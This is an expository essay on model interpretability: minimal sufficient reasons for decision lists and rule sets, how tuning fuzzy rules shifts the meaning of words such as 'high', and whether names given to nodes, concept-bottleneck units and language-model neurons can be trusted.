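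A correct explanation of a rule list's prediction can be built from the conditions of the rule that fired and, for each earlier rule with a different label, the first of its conditions that failed. This set is always sufficient for the prediction, but often not minimal.

Finding a minimal set is hard in general. Ten earlier rules with three conditions each give up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to choose one failed condition from each rule. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) prove in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find a sufficient reason for every list in polynomial time. *No silver bullet* adds that even deciding whether any change to the inputs would change a list's prediction is NP-complete.

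Those are worst-case results. A person can work out the reasons for a three-line list in their head, and software can handle longer lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva analyzed 360 rule lists, learned from 72 datasets and ranging from 6 to 2,055 rules, using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. For each list, the program found all the sufficient reasons for every case in the dataset within 30 minutes. Most cases had only one sufficient reason.

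On some data, though, the reasons averaged nearly 16 inputs, so removing every unnecessary input doesn't guarantee an explanation that people can take in.

### Rule sets: rules that disagree

If the first two rules of the loan list were an unordered set, they would give applicant A conflicting labels, which Siala and colleagues call negative overlap. Neither rule states the vote or fixed preference that settles the conflict. If "default" always wins, the missed payments are still a sufficient reason for the prediction. If the rules vote, a third rule could change the result, and neither of the first two explains the label by itself.

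Siala and colleagues also work out when a reader can trust the matching rule as the reason for the prediction. In a rule set where every possible case matches at least one rule, the conditions of the rule that fired guarantee its label if no rule with a different label can ever match at the same time. If none of those conditions is redundant, they are a sufficient reason, which a person can read directly from the rule.

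Without those properties, the task is at least as hard as it is for lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that finding a sufficient reason in a rule set is at least as hard as any problem in the class Dᴾ, whose problems combine two kinds of check. Here, one check is that the conditions force the label in every case, and the other is that dropping any one of them would let some case get another label. Even this result assumes that the set gives each case exactly one label, and *No silver bullet* reports no known rigorous learning method that guarantees this.

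### How often standard toolkits produce these faults

Izza and colleagues tested trees from two programs on 67 public datasets. In trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, an average of 32 percent of the paths had at least one unneeded input. In trees from ITI, an older program, the average was 47 percent. Some trees had unneeded inputs on more than 85 percent of their paths. They also checked 24 trees printed as examples in textbooks and papers, including the first figure in the book that introduced CART, and every tree had at least one path with an unneeded input.

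*No silver bullet* measured the share of conditions in each explanation that were unneeded. For trees, the explanation was the path, and for lists it came from the recipe above. The share varied widely between datasets. At worst, the average for a dataset was about 60 percent for IAI's trees, about 50 percent for lists from CN2, a classic rule learner, and higher still for ITI's trees. These figures are for the worst datasets, not typical explanations. On many datasets, at least some explanations had no unneeded conditions.

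The 2025 experiments by Siala and colleagues covered trees from IAI and scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and rule sets from the toolkits Orange and Boomer.

| | scikit-learn trees | IAI trees | Orange rule sets | Boomer rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 196 | 177 | 127 | 180 |
| Ran out of time | 21 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Average number of rules or leaves | 35 | 17 | 175 | 97 |
| Models with a globally redundant condition | 175 | 135 | 13 | 20 |
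| Share of conditions redundant in those models | 33% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Pairs of rules with different labels that can both match | none | none | 50% | 99% |

The trees had many redundant conditions but no overlap, because each case follows exactly one path. The rule sets had the opposite problem. Siala and colleagues suggest that optimal trees, such as IAI's, tend to reduce redundancy. But IAI's trees were also half the size of scikit-learn's, which may explain much of the difference. In trees that predict numbers, global redundancy almost disappeared, because two leaves rarely predict exactly the same number.

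Siala and colleagues say they expected Boomer's 99 percent. Boomer produces boosted rules, which are meant to apply together and add up. Orange's 50 percent is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation. The test checked whether any conceivable case could match both rules, requiring only basic consistency (a length can't be both 17 and over 30, for example). The longest rule in an Orange rule set had about three conditions on average, and two short rules about different inputs can nearly always match the same imaginary person, so the figure doesn't show how many real applicants would meet conflicting rules.

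IDS, the rule-set method that balances accuracy against simplicity, instead counts overlap only on cases in the dataset. *No silver bullet* objects that rules can then conflict on new cases. A lender would want to know how often rules conflict among realistic future applicants, which neither measure shows.

The evidence on lists is also incomplete. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out recent methods for learning very short lists, partly because those methods produced only a couple of rules, too few to be of interest for the study. Advocates of readable models would recommend these short lists, which have much less room for surplus conditions. Short trees can still contain them, however. Izza and colleagues checked four published trees from GOSDT and its forerunner, with between five and nine leaves, and found that 55 to 75 percent of the paths had an unneeded input.

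### Two meanings of "explanation"

A defender of readable models can reply that a path is still a true record of the computation. The program did check whether the applicant had a guarantor, and it checked savings only because there was none. *No silver bullet* attributes to Rudin and to Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, the view that a readable model is its own explanation. In this sense, an explanation is the procedure that led to the label. For Marques-Silva and his colleagues, it is a set of input values that guarantees the label and includes no unnecessary values.

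The procedure and the sufficient reason can both be right about the same tree, because they answer different questions. The team that found the asthma rule needed the procedure because it had to know what to change in the model. A sufficient reason would not have shown which line to edit, because it depends on the classifier's overall behaviour rather than any one line. An applicant who wants to know which facts about them settled the decision needs the sufficient reason. The path through the tree is a poor substitute, since it can change when someone reorders the questions, even if every prediction stays the same.

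Sufficient reasons have weaknesses too. When a case has several, someone must choose which to give, and a lender could pick the least embarrassing one. The definition also covers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones such as Siala and colleagues' example of an unemployed person with a salary above $50,000. Unless someone adds constraints to the calculation that exclude these combinations, a reason may include a condition that is needed only to rule out people who can't exist.

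The strongest conclusion from this work is that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable at all. Izza and colleagues draw it only if interpretability means having short explanations. Short explanations are reasonable to want, but they aren't the only reasonable goal, and a redundant condition on a path with three conditions does little harm if the reader knows it may be redundant. *No silver bullet* also assumes that most people couldn't find the minimal reasons by inspecting a model. This seems likely for long lists, but the experiments measured models and didn't test any readers.

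The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. McTavish and colleagues, who work on Rashomon sets of decision trees, proposed in 2025 rewriting each tree in its shortest logical form, partly to get explanations shorter than its paths. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replied that this can take exponential time and that faster methods give the same answers. *No silver bullet* also accepts that there are good reasons to use readable models, one being that software can efficiently compute rigorous explanations for them. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree to remove the surplus conditions from every path. A lender can therefore keep its tree, store the path as a record of what the program did, and send the applicant a sufficient reason.

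## How tuning fuzzy rules for accuracy changes what their words mean

Anyone can check whether an income meets a condition such as "$40,000 or less." Fuzzy rules instead use words such as "low" and "high," which a reader can't check without knowing which values they cover in the model. Tuning the model for accuracy can change those values without changing the wording of the rule.

A fuzzy condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1, as in FERL, the rule learner tested on 30 datasets. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 for words without a sharp boundary, such as "tall". A curve called the membership function gives each height its degree, and this curve is all that "tall" means inside the model.

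### From a number to a label

Suppose a clinic predicts diabetes from fasting blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre, with two rules:

1. If glucose is normal, predict "no diabetes".
2. If glucose is high, predict "diabetes".

"Normal" is a triangle that rises from 0 at 60 to 1 at 90 and falls back to 0 at 120. "High" rises from 0 at 90 to 1 at 120 and stays there. For a patient with a glucose of 102, "normal" holds to degree (120 − 102) ÷ 30 = 0.6 and "high" to degree 0.4. According to *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a fuzzy classifier usually computes how well a case matches every rule and picks the best match. Here, that gives "no diabetes". When a rule joins several conditions with "and", many systems use the lowest of their degrees.

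Fuzzy rules can also predict numbers. If the first rule's conclusion were "10 percent risk" and the second's "60 percent risk", a common method would average the two, weighted by their degrees: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 percent.

### When the curves move

Suppose that 70 of the 100 training patients with a glucose between 105 and 135 don't have diabetes, perhaps because many of them had eaten before the test. The curves for "normal" and "high" cross at 105, so the rules label all 100 "diabetes" and mislabel 70 of them. A tuning program that minimizes only errors might move the peak of "normal" to 120 and its right-hand end to 150, and make "high" rise between 120 and 150. The curves then cross at 135, and the rules mislabel only 30 of these patients.

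| Glucose | "Normal" before | "High" before | Label before | "Normal" after | "High" after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0 | no diabetes | 0.5 | 0 | no diabetes |
| 102 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no diabetes | 0.7 | 0 | no diabetes |
| 114 | 0.2 | 0.8 | diabetes | 0.9 | 0 | no diabetes |
| 130 | 0 | 1 | diabetes | 0.67 | 0.33 | no diabetes |
| 150 | 0 | 1 | diabetes | 0 | 1 | diabetes |

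Doctors diagnose diabetes at a fasting glucose of 126 or higher, but the tuned model treats 130 as mostly "normal" and 90 as only half "normal". A doctor who reads the first rule will still agree with it, because its wording hasn't changed. A test on similar patients would show only that accuracy had improved. If the rule had read "below about 135", the doctor might have asked whether the patients had really fasted.

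Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, trace the problem to a change in how these systems were built. Until about 1990, researchers mostly wrote the rules from expert knowledge and took their readability for granted. In the 1990s they turned to learning from data and put accuracy first. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, complained that most work on automatic tuning had disregarded interpretability and effectively produced black boxes. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, make the same criticism of ANFIS, a well-known method that tunes the curves like weights in a neural network. The curves often end up overlapping or irregular, and the words they define lose their meaning.

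### Limits on the curves

One response is to constrain the tuning program. Alonso and colleagues list the usual constraints. Every word needs at least one value that fully belongs to it, and the curves must keep the words in order, such as "low", "normal", "high". The curves must also be distinct and together cover the whole range, so that every value belongs to some word to a minimum degree, usually 0.5. Distinctness and coverage conflict, because curves that are far apart leave values between them that no word describes. A common compromise is to make neighbouring curves cross at 0.5, as the clinic's original curves do.

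These constraints come mostly from researchers' judgement. A user study in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) found that some published criteria made rules much easier to interpret, while others mattered less than expected.

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability in the Multiobjective*, also let each corner of a triangle move at most half the distance to the next corner. The peak of "normal" can then move only between 75 and 105.

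But these limits still allow two words to merge. Suppose "low" peaks at 60 and falls to 0 at 90. Its peak may rise to 75 and its end to 105, while the peak of "normal" may fall to 75 and its end to 105. If both shifted that far, their curves would be identical above 75. If one rule gave patients with low glucose a 30 percent risk of returning to hospital and another gave those with normal glucose 10 percent, the system would predict 20 percent for a patient at 85, a figure found in neither rule.

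Gacto and colleagues therefore also measure how much the curves have changed, with an index called GM3M:

GM3M = ∛(δ × γ × ρ)

Here δ is 1 minus the fraction of the maximum allowed distance that a peak has moved. The second measure, γ, compares the ratio of the triangle's left and right widths before and after tuning, and ρ compares its area before and after. Each measure is 1 if nothing has changed, and the model's value for each is that of its worst curve.

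If the peak of "normal" moves from 90 to 100 and its ends don't move, δ is 1 − 10/15 = 0.33. The ratio of the widths changes from 1 to 2, so γ is 0.5, and the area is the same, so ρ is 1. This gives a GM3M of 0.55. When "low" and "normal" merge, both peaks have moved as far as they can, so δ and GM3M are zero.

The index measures only the distance from the starting curves. Gacto and colleagues recommend that an expert supply those curves, but their experiments started from evenly spaced triangles. A word scores 1 if its curve hasn't moved, even if the curve covered the wrong values to begin with.

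### Searching for a range of models

The other standard response is to let the user choose how much drift to accept. In the method of Gacto and colleagues, an evolutionary program encodes each candidate model as a list of the rules to keep and the positions of every triangle's corners. It combines and mutates the better candidates, scoring each on error, number of rules and GM3M. It keeps a model if no other is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. This produces a set of models ranging from the most readable to the most accurate.

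In *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs* (2014), Galende, Gacto and colleagues used a version of this search on nine datasets. The results below are for one rule learner on 1,056 electrical maintenance records, averaged over 30 runs. The task was to predict a number, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values.

| Model | Test error | Rules | GM3M |
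|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 133,565 | 88.8 | 1.00 |
| Midway between fewest rules and lowest error | 62,262 | 24.5 | 0.54 |
| Midway between highest GM3M and lowest error | 38,261 | 32.3 | 0.61 |
| Lowest error | 37,644 | 32.5 | 0.54 |

The most accurate model had 72 percent less squared error than the original and fewer than half as many rules, but the meanings of its words had changed a lot. Part of the improvement may have come from removing bad rules rather than from moving the curves. Some of the change in meaning also improved accuracy very little, since in the last two rows, raising GM3M from 0.54 to 0.61 increased the error by less than 2 percent. In an example from Gacto and colleagues using the same data, tuning alone cut the test error by about 37 percent with GM3M still close to 1.

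They also found that the search with all three goals produced more accurate models than one that pursued accuracy alone. They attribute this to the extra goals, which keep the candidates more varied. A search that minimizes only error can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so preserving the words' meanings doesn't always reduce accuracy in practice.

Galende and colleagues added a fourth score, the rule meaning index. For each rule, they feed the whole model an input from the centre of the rule's conditions and check how well the output fits the rule's conclusion. The model's score is the lowest score among its rules. On the maintenance data, this score rose from 0.25 before tuning to 0.54 for the most accurate model, so the rules described the model's output better even though the meanings of their words had changed. With this learner, the score rose on six of the nine datasets and fell on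 two. It stayed at zero on the earthquake data, where the full model's output did not fit the conclusion of at least one rule at all.

### Deriving the constraints from language

Bodenhofer and Bauer asked what it would take for a fuzzy system to respect its words. People know that "small" comes before "medium" without knowing which numbers either word covers. The curves should preserve such relations. If S(u) is the fuzzy set for the word u, the condition is

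if R(u, v) holds between two words, then Q(S(u), S(v)) must hold between their fuzzy sets

where R is a relation such as "comes before" and Q is its counterpart for curves.

Requiring the words to be in order isn't enough, because all three could share one curve and still meet that requirement. Bodenhofer and Bauer therefore add other conditions that the words imply. For example, nothing is both "small" and "at least medium", and "small or medium" means the same as "at most medium". They compute "and" by adding the two degrees of membership and subtracting 1, with a minimum of 0, and "or" by adding the degrees, with a maximum of 1.

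They then prove that, if every word has at least one full member, all these relations hold exactly when three conditions are met:

- The curves are in the right order.
- No curve dips in the middle. If 80 and 100 are both fairly normal, 90 can't be less normal than both.
- At every value, the degrees for the three words add up to 1.

Researchers already used these constraints as rules of thumb, and the theorem derives them from ordinary language. The constraints also make tuning simpler. Three separate four-cornered curves need 12 numbers, but curves that meet the conditions need only four, once the designer has chosen the shape of the slopes. The four numbers mark where "small" stops being fully true, where "medium" starts and stops being fully true, and where "large" starts. Bodenhofer and Bauer argue that the restriction needn't reduce accuracy much. They don't test this in the paper but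 cite earlier studies, several of which Bodenhofer co-wrote.

The clinic's tuned curves fail the third condition, because at 90 "low" has already fallen to 0, "high" hasn't started to rise, and "normal" holds only to degree 0.5. The program could fix this by making "low" fall more slowly, from 1 at 60 to 0 at 120. All three conditions would then hold, even though a glucose of 130 would still be mostly "normal". The conditions only cover how the words relate to one another, so curves can meet them even when the whole scale has shifted. GM3M can reveal such a shift, provided the starting curves were right.

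### Testing the logic of a rule base

Corrado Mencar and his colleagues at the University of Bari consider a fuzzy system comprehensible if the meaning its curves define is *cointensive* with the meaning a person takes from its rules, which means that the two refer to nearly the same things. Nobody can directly measure the meaning a person takes from the rules. In *Interpretability Assessment of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers*, Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009) instead test whether the rules obey the laws of logic, as readers can be expected to assume when rules are written like logical statements.

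As Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, describe it, the test works like this:

1. Treat each condition, such as "glucose is high", as a statement that is simply true or false.
2. Use the laws of logic to shorten the rules as far as possible without changing what they imply.
3. Run the shortened rules as a fuzzy system and compare its performance with the original's.
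4. If the two perform similarly, count the original as interpretable in this sense. If they don't, a person who reasons logically from the rules will be wrong about what the system does.

Suppose a clinic's rules are "if glucose is high and the patient is young, predict diabetes", "if glucose is high and the patient is old, predict diabetes" and "if glucose is normal, predict no diabetes". If everyone is either young or old, a reader can conclude that age makes no difference and shorten the first two rules to "if glucose is high, predict diabetes".

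Suppose tuning has pulled the age curves apart, so that a 45-year-old is "young" and "old" only to degree 0.3 each. With the original glucose curves, a value of 108 is "high" to degree 0.6 and "normal" to degree 0.4. The first two rules each hold to degree 0.3, the lower of their two degrees, so the third rule, which holds to degree 0.4, sets the label to "no diabetes". The shortened rule holds to degree 0.6, so using it changes the label to "diabetes". If the age curves had crossed at 0.5, both versions would have predicted "diabetes".

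When Mencar and colleagues applied the test to existing classifiers for a well-known benchmark dataset, some failed even though they were interpretable by structural measures. *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context* (2011) applied the test to classifiers that predict the course of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, and that were also highly interpretable in structure. It concludes that cointension can be used to judge such classifiers by their meaning, including the effect of how they combine their rules. This supports the test's usefulness but doesn't estimate how often medical classifiers fail it.

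Similar performance is a fairly weak standard, because two rule bases can each classify 85 percent of patients correctly and still give different labels to as many as 30 percent. Comparing their labels patient by patient would be stricter. Like Bodenhofer and Bauer's conditions, the test can also miss a shift of the whole scale, since the rules may stay logical even when "normal" includes 130.

Mencar, Castiello and colleagues have also used logical shortening to build classifiers. In *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), they report that the resulting models had good accuracy and high cointension and were simple enough to read.

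### Recent learners with fixed or limited words

The simplest way to prevent drift is to keep the curves fixed. The tree learner of Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues gives every numerical input the words "low", "medium" and "high", and places their curves by percentiles of the training data before it learns any rules. It then grows a tree greedily, as CART does, but chooses among these conditions instead of searching for thresholds. In a second version, a program first tunes the curves to separate the classes. It stores each corner of the curves as an increase over the previous one, so the words can't change order or leave a gap.

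| Average over 10 datasets | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree, fixed words | 76.9% | 10 |
| Fuzzy tree, tuned words | 79.7% | – |
| Genetic fuzzy classifier, fixed words | 76.9% | 7 |
| Fuzzy Rule Reasoner, fixed words | 81.1% | 14 |
| RIPPER | 76.9% | 16 |
| CART | 81.8% | 40 |
| C4.5 | 83.6% | 132 |

Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 2.75 percentage points, but nearly all of this came from one artificial dataset, on which accuracy rose from 59.9 to 83.7 percent. On the other nine, the average gain was about 0.4 points, and on two of them accuracy fell. The Fuzzy Rule Reasoner, which learns its rules by the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, did better with fixed words than the tree did with tuned ones. On these datasets, finding better rules usually helped more than moving the curves that define the words. But most of the datasets are small, and seven of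 the ten have fewer than 700 cases.

Trillo, Del Moral and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable classifier with adaptive optimisation for medical data*, start from evenly spaced triangles, with three words per input for general rules and five for rules that describe exceptions. A genetic algorithm then selects rules and adjusts their parameters by at most 0.5 in either direction. On nine medical datasets, they report accuracy as good as or better than that of leading methods, with fewer rules.

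*A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from cases as they arrive. It divides each input into three fuzzy sets and adjusts the numbers in the rules' conclusions. The classifier was more accurate than one standard online method on every dataset, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from another's. However, it took much longer to train, especially with many inputs.

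A word with a fixed meaning can still mislead if that meaning is poorly chosen. In the fuzzy tree, "high" is fully true from the 60th percentile, so about 40 percent of the training patients have fully "high" glucose even if all of them are healthy. The curves for "low" and "medium" also overlap so much that their degrees add up to 1.5 at some values, which breaks Bodenhofer and Bauer's third condition. A clinic could avoid both problems by having a doctor draw the curves, since the tree learner accepts any curves.

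## Whether the name on a part of a model can be believed

A fuzzy word such as "high" at least comes with a curve that a reader can inspect, but most part names come without one and are just words that somebody has attached to a node or a neuron.

### The sprinkler diagram

The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws models of cause and effect as arrows between named nodes. In a well-known example, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. If we add probabilities, we can use the model to calculate, for example, how likely it is to have rained, given that the sidewalk is slippery.

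The names make this model look about as readable as a model can get. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the mathematics doesn't depend on them. Replacing them with random strings turns "if it rained and the sprinkler was off, the sidewalk is wet with probability 0.9" into "if K7 is 1 and B2 is 0, then Q4 is 1 with probability 0.9". Every calculation comes out the same, but the reader no longer knows what the model is about. The same mathematics could describe Wentworth's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of those affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting how much he gets done the next day.

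Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, and that naming those quantities only makes it look as though somebody has done this. A researcher who finds a node named "tree" has to check that it responds reliably to trees, just as they would with a neuron they suspect detects trees, because the name is no evidence that it does. Wentworth adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are beating the alternatives, since their unnamed parts make our ignorance obvious.

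He calls the names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language used in much early AI research, and the complaint dates from that period. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, as if the name established what the loop did. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised his colleagues to name the loop G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

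### What survives the replies

A review of Wentworth's post objects that the title is too strong because it ignores the model's size. A model with five unnamed numbers is easier to work out than one with 5,000. The difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters, because neither model is readable. The sprinkler model is small enough that anyone with old weather reports and daily records of K7, B2 and the rest could probably find the rain column in an afternoon. Nobody could do that by hand for a billion nodes that a program had learned from data.

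A model can also have a readable structure without meaningful names. A person can follow a small decision tree from its tests to its class label even if the tests are on variables called K7 and B2, but can't tell whether K7 has anything to do with rain. Commenters on the post argued that structure is worth a lot by itself. If researchers found that a neural network was running a standard inference algorithm over a huge web of unnamed nodes, they would know how the network makes inferences, but not what the nodes represent. Someone who builds such a web on purpose knows from the start how it makes inferences.

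For rule lists, the most important reply is that some names refer to things people have measured. "Income" in the loan list refers to a figure the lender collected from applicants. If someone renamed the column K7, the lender could recover the meaning by checking where the figures came from. Such names can still mislead, as "heart rate" did in the pneumonia data, but that fault was in the records, and the team could find it by looking at them.

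Wentworth is right that a name adds no evidence about what a part does, but he goes too far in concluding that the older kinds of model are no more readable than neural networks. His argument is strongest for parts that nobody measured, such as a hidden node in a learned diagram or a neuron. A short rule list has no such parts, only inputs and class labels.

### Models built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is designed from the start to have parts that match their names. The first stage takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and estimates named concepts, such as "red breast" and "curved bill". The second stage, which is usually simple, predicts the species from those estimates alone. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used this design in their bird experiment.

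A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct them. If the first stage mistakes a shadow for a black wing, the user can set "black wing" to 0, and the second stage predicts again.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain how this can go wrong. Developers often train both stages together to minimize

training loss = λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the class label)

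where λ sets how much the concepts matter. This formula rewards a unit for predicting its concept, but nothing in it penalizes the unit for carrying other information as well. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws the distinction in terms from information theory. A representation is *sufficient* if it retains all the information about its concept, and *minimal* if it contains only that.

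Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumor grade, which is how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. Training can then store hints of spread in the units for the concepts that are there. With invented numbers, the output of the "high grade" unit might look like this:

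| True grade | Has the cancer spread? | Unit's output | Grade, with a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.05 | low |
| Low | Yes | 0.40 | low |
| High | No | 0.60 | high |
| High | Yes | 0.95 | high |

The unit gets the grade right every time, so its concept accuracy is 100 percent. But the second stage can also learn to use the unit's value to predict whether the cancer has spread. Suppose a doctor sees 0.60, knows that the tumor is high grade, and changes the value to 1 to confirm it. The second stage responds to 1 as it would to 0.95, so it recommends treatment for a cancer that has spread.

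Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) has a stranger example, in which the unit for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because this helps the model predict the label "male".

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a unit reveals about the class label than its concept really does. For concept i, the score is

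CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y) ÷ H(y) − I(cᵢ, y) ÷ H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, I is how much knowing another quantity reduces it, ĉᵢ is the unit's output, and cᵢ is the concept's true value. In the biopsy example, suppose that 50 of 100 tumors are high grade, that the cancer has spread in 40 of these and in 10 of the other 50, and that the label depends only on spread. Knowing the true grade removes 28 percent of the uncertainty about the label. Knowing the unit's output removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

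Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other with λ at 0.01. Both were 100 percent accurate on the concepts and on the labels. The researchers then replaced every estimated concept with its true value, which should have done no harm. The model with λ at 0.1 did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts, but the model with λ at 0.01 scored 67 points lower. Across eight sets of experiments, models with higher leakage scores tended to do worse after such corrections, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

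In "hard" models, the second stage receives only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. This leaves little room for extra information, and measured leakage is close to zero. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard models with three "soft" ones, which pass on richer values, and with an ordinary neural network.

| Accuracy on the class labels | Concepts per class | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
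|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On the birds, using named concepts barely reduced accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes, and a second stage given the true yes-or-no value of every concept reached only about 12 percent accuracy. The soft models identify the concepts correctly 98 or 99 percent of the time, but they must therefore get about 60 percentage points of their accuracy from something other than those yes-or-no values. A user who read the list of parts as the reason for a prediction would miss most of what produced it.

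*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a list of numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The score measures each unit separately, so even a small average can mean a lot of leakage in total. If 20 units each leaked an independent 5 percent of the label, together they could reveal all of it. The lowest score, 0.002, was for a model whose units play no part in the prediction, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

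Some developers deliberately let the second stage bypass the concepts by also giving it an unrestricted summary of the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing such a bypass can substantially reduce performance. When the list of concepts is incomplete, the second stage has to get the missing information some other way, and a channel with no name misleads the user less than a unit named "grade" that also encodes metastases.

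A unit that leaks nothing can still have the wrong name. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial pictures in which one attribute of a bird had changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, and correctly dropped the old one 50 to 61 percent of the time. The hard models did no better than the soft ones. The models had probably memorized which attributes go with which species. A unit named "red breast" may therefore detect species that usually have red breasts, and the difference is hidden as long as every bird looks typical.

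Heat maps showing where in the picture a unit gets its evidence support the same conclusion, though less reliably. On Pascal-Part, only 5 to 10 percent of the evidence for a part came from the region that people had marked. On the birds, the figure was 26 to 40 percent with one way of drawing the heat map and 53 to 68 percent with another.

### Names that people give to neurons afterwards

The parts of a language model start without names. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a neuron produces a number called its activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state, which later layers use.

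To name a neuron automatically, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the name, they ask another model to predict from the name alone how strongly the neuron will fire on other text. They then compare the prediction with how strongly the neuron actually fires.

Early attempts to name neurons gave poor results. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned to naming "features" instead. They found these with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a long list.

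In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remain unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

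Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape they share.

These examples show that a neuron can have one job without having an accurate short name. Someone who called the first neuron "iy" would wrongly expect it not to respond to "do it yourself". People are also good at finding connections between things they have seen side by side, which makes it easy to class a neuron as having "one main job". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on which activations are weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one thing. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris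 Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

Work at Anthropic partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the word "John", but the automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

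Even if every neuron had a correct name, the model might still be unreadable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold, but the smallest model already needed 121,000. Nobody can read 121,000 names per token, though software might search them for the few that matter to a given question.

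### What a name should predict

McDermott's advice to rename the loop suggests testing a part's name by showing someone only the name and seeing how much they can predict about the part.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire had AI agents run experiments on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that fire the neuron from random ones with 95 percent accuracy.

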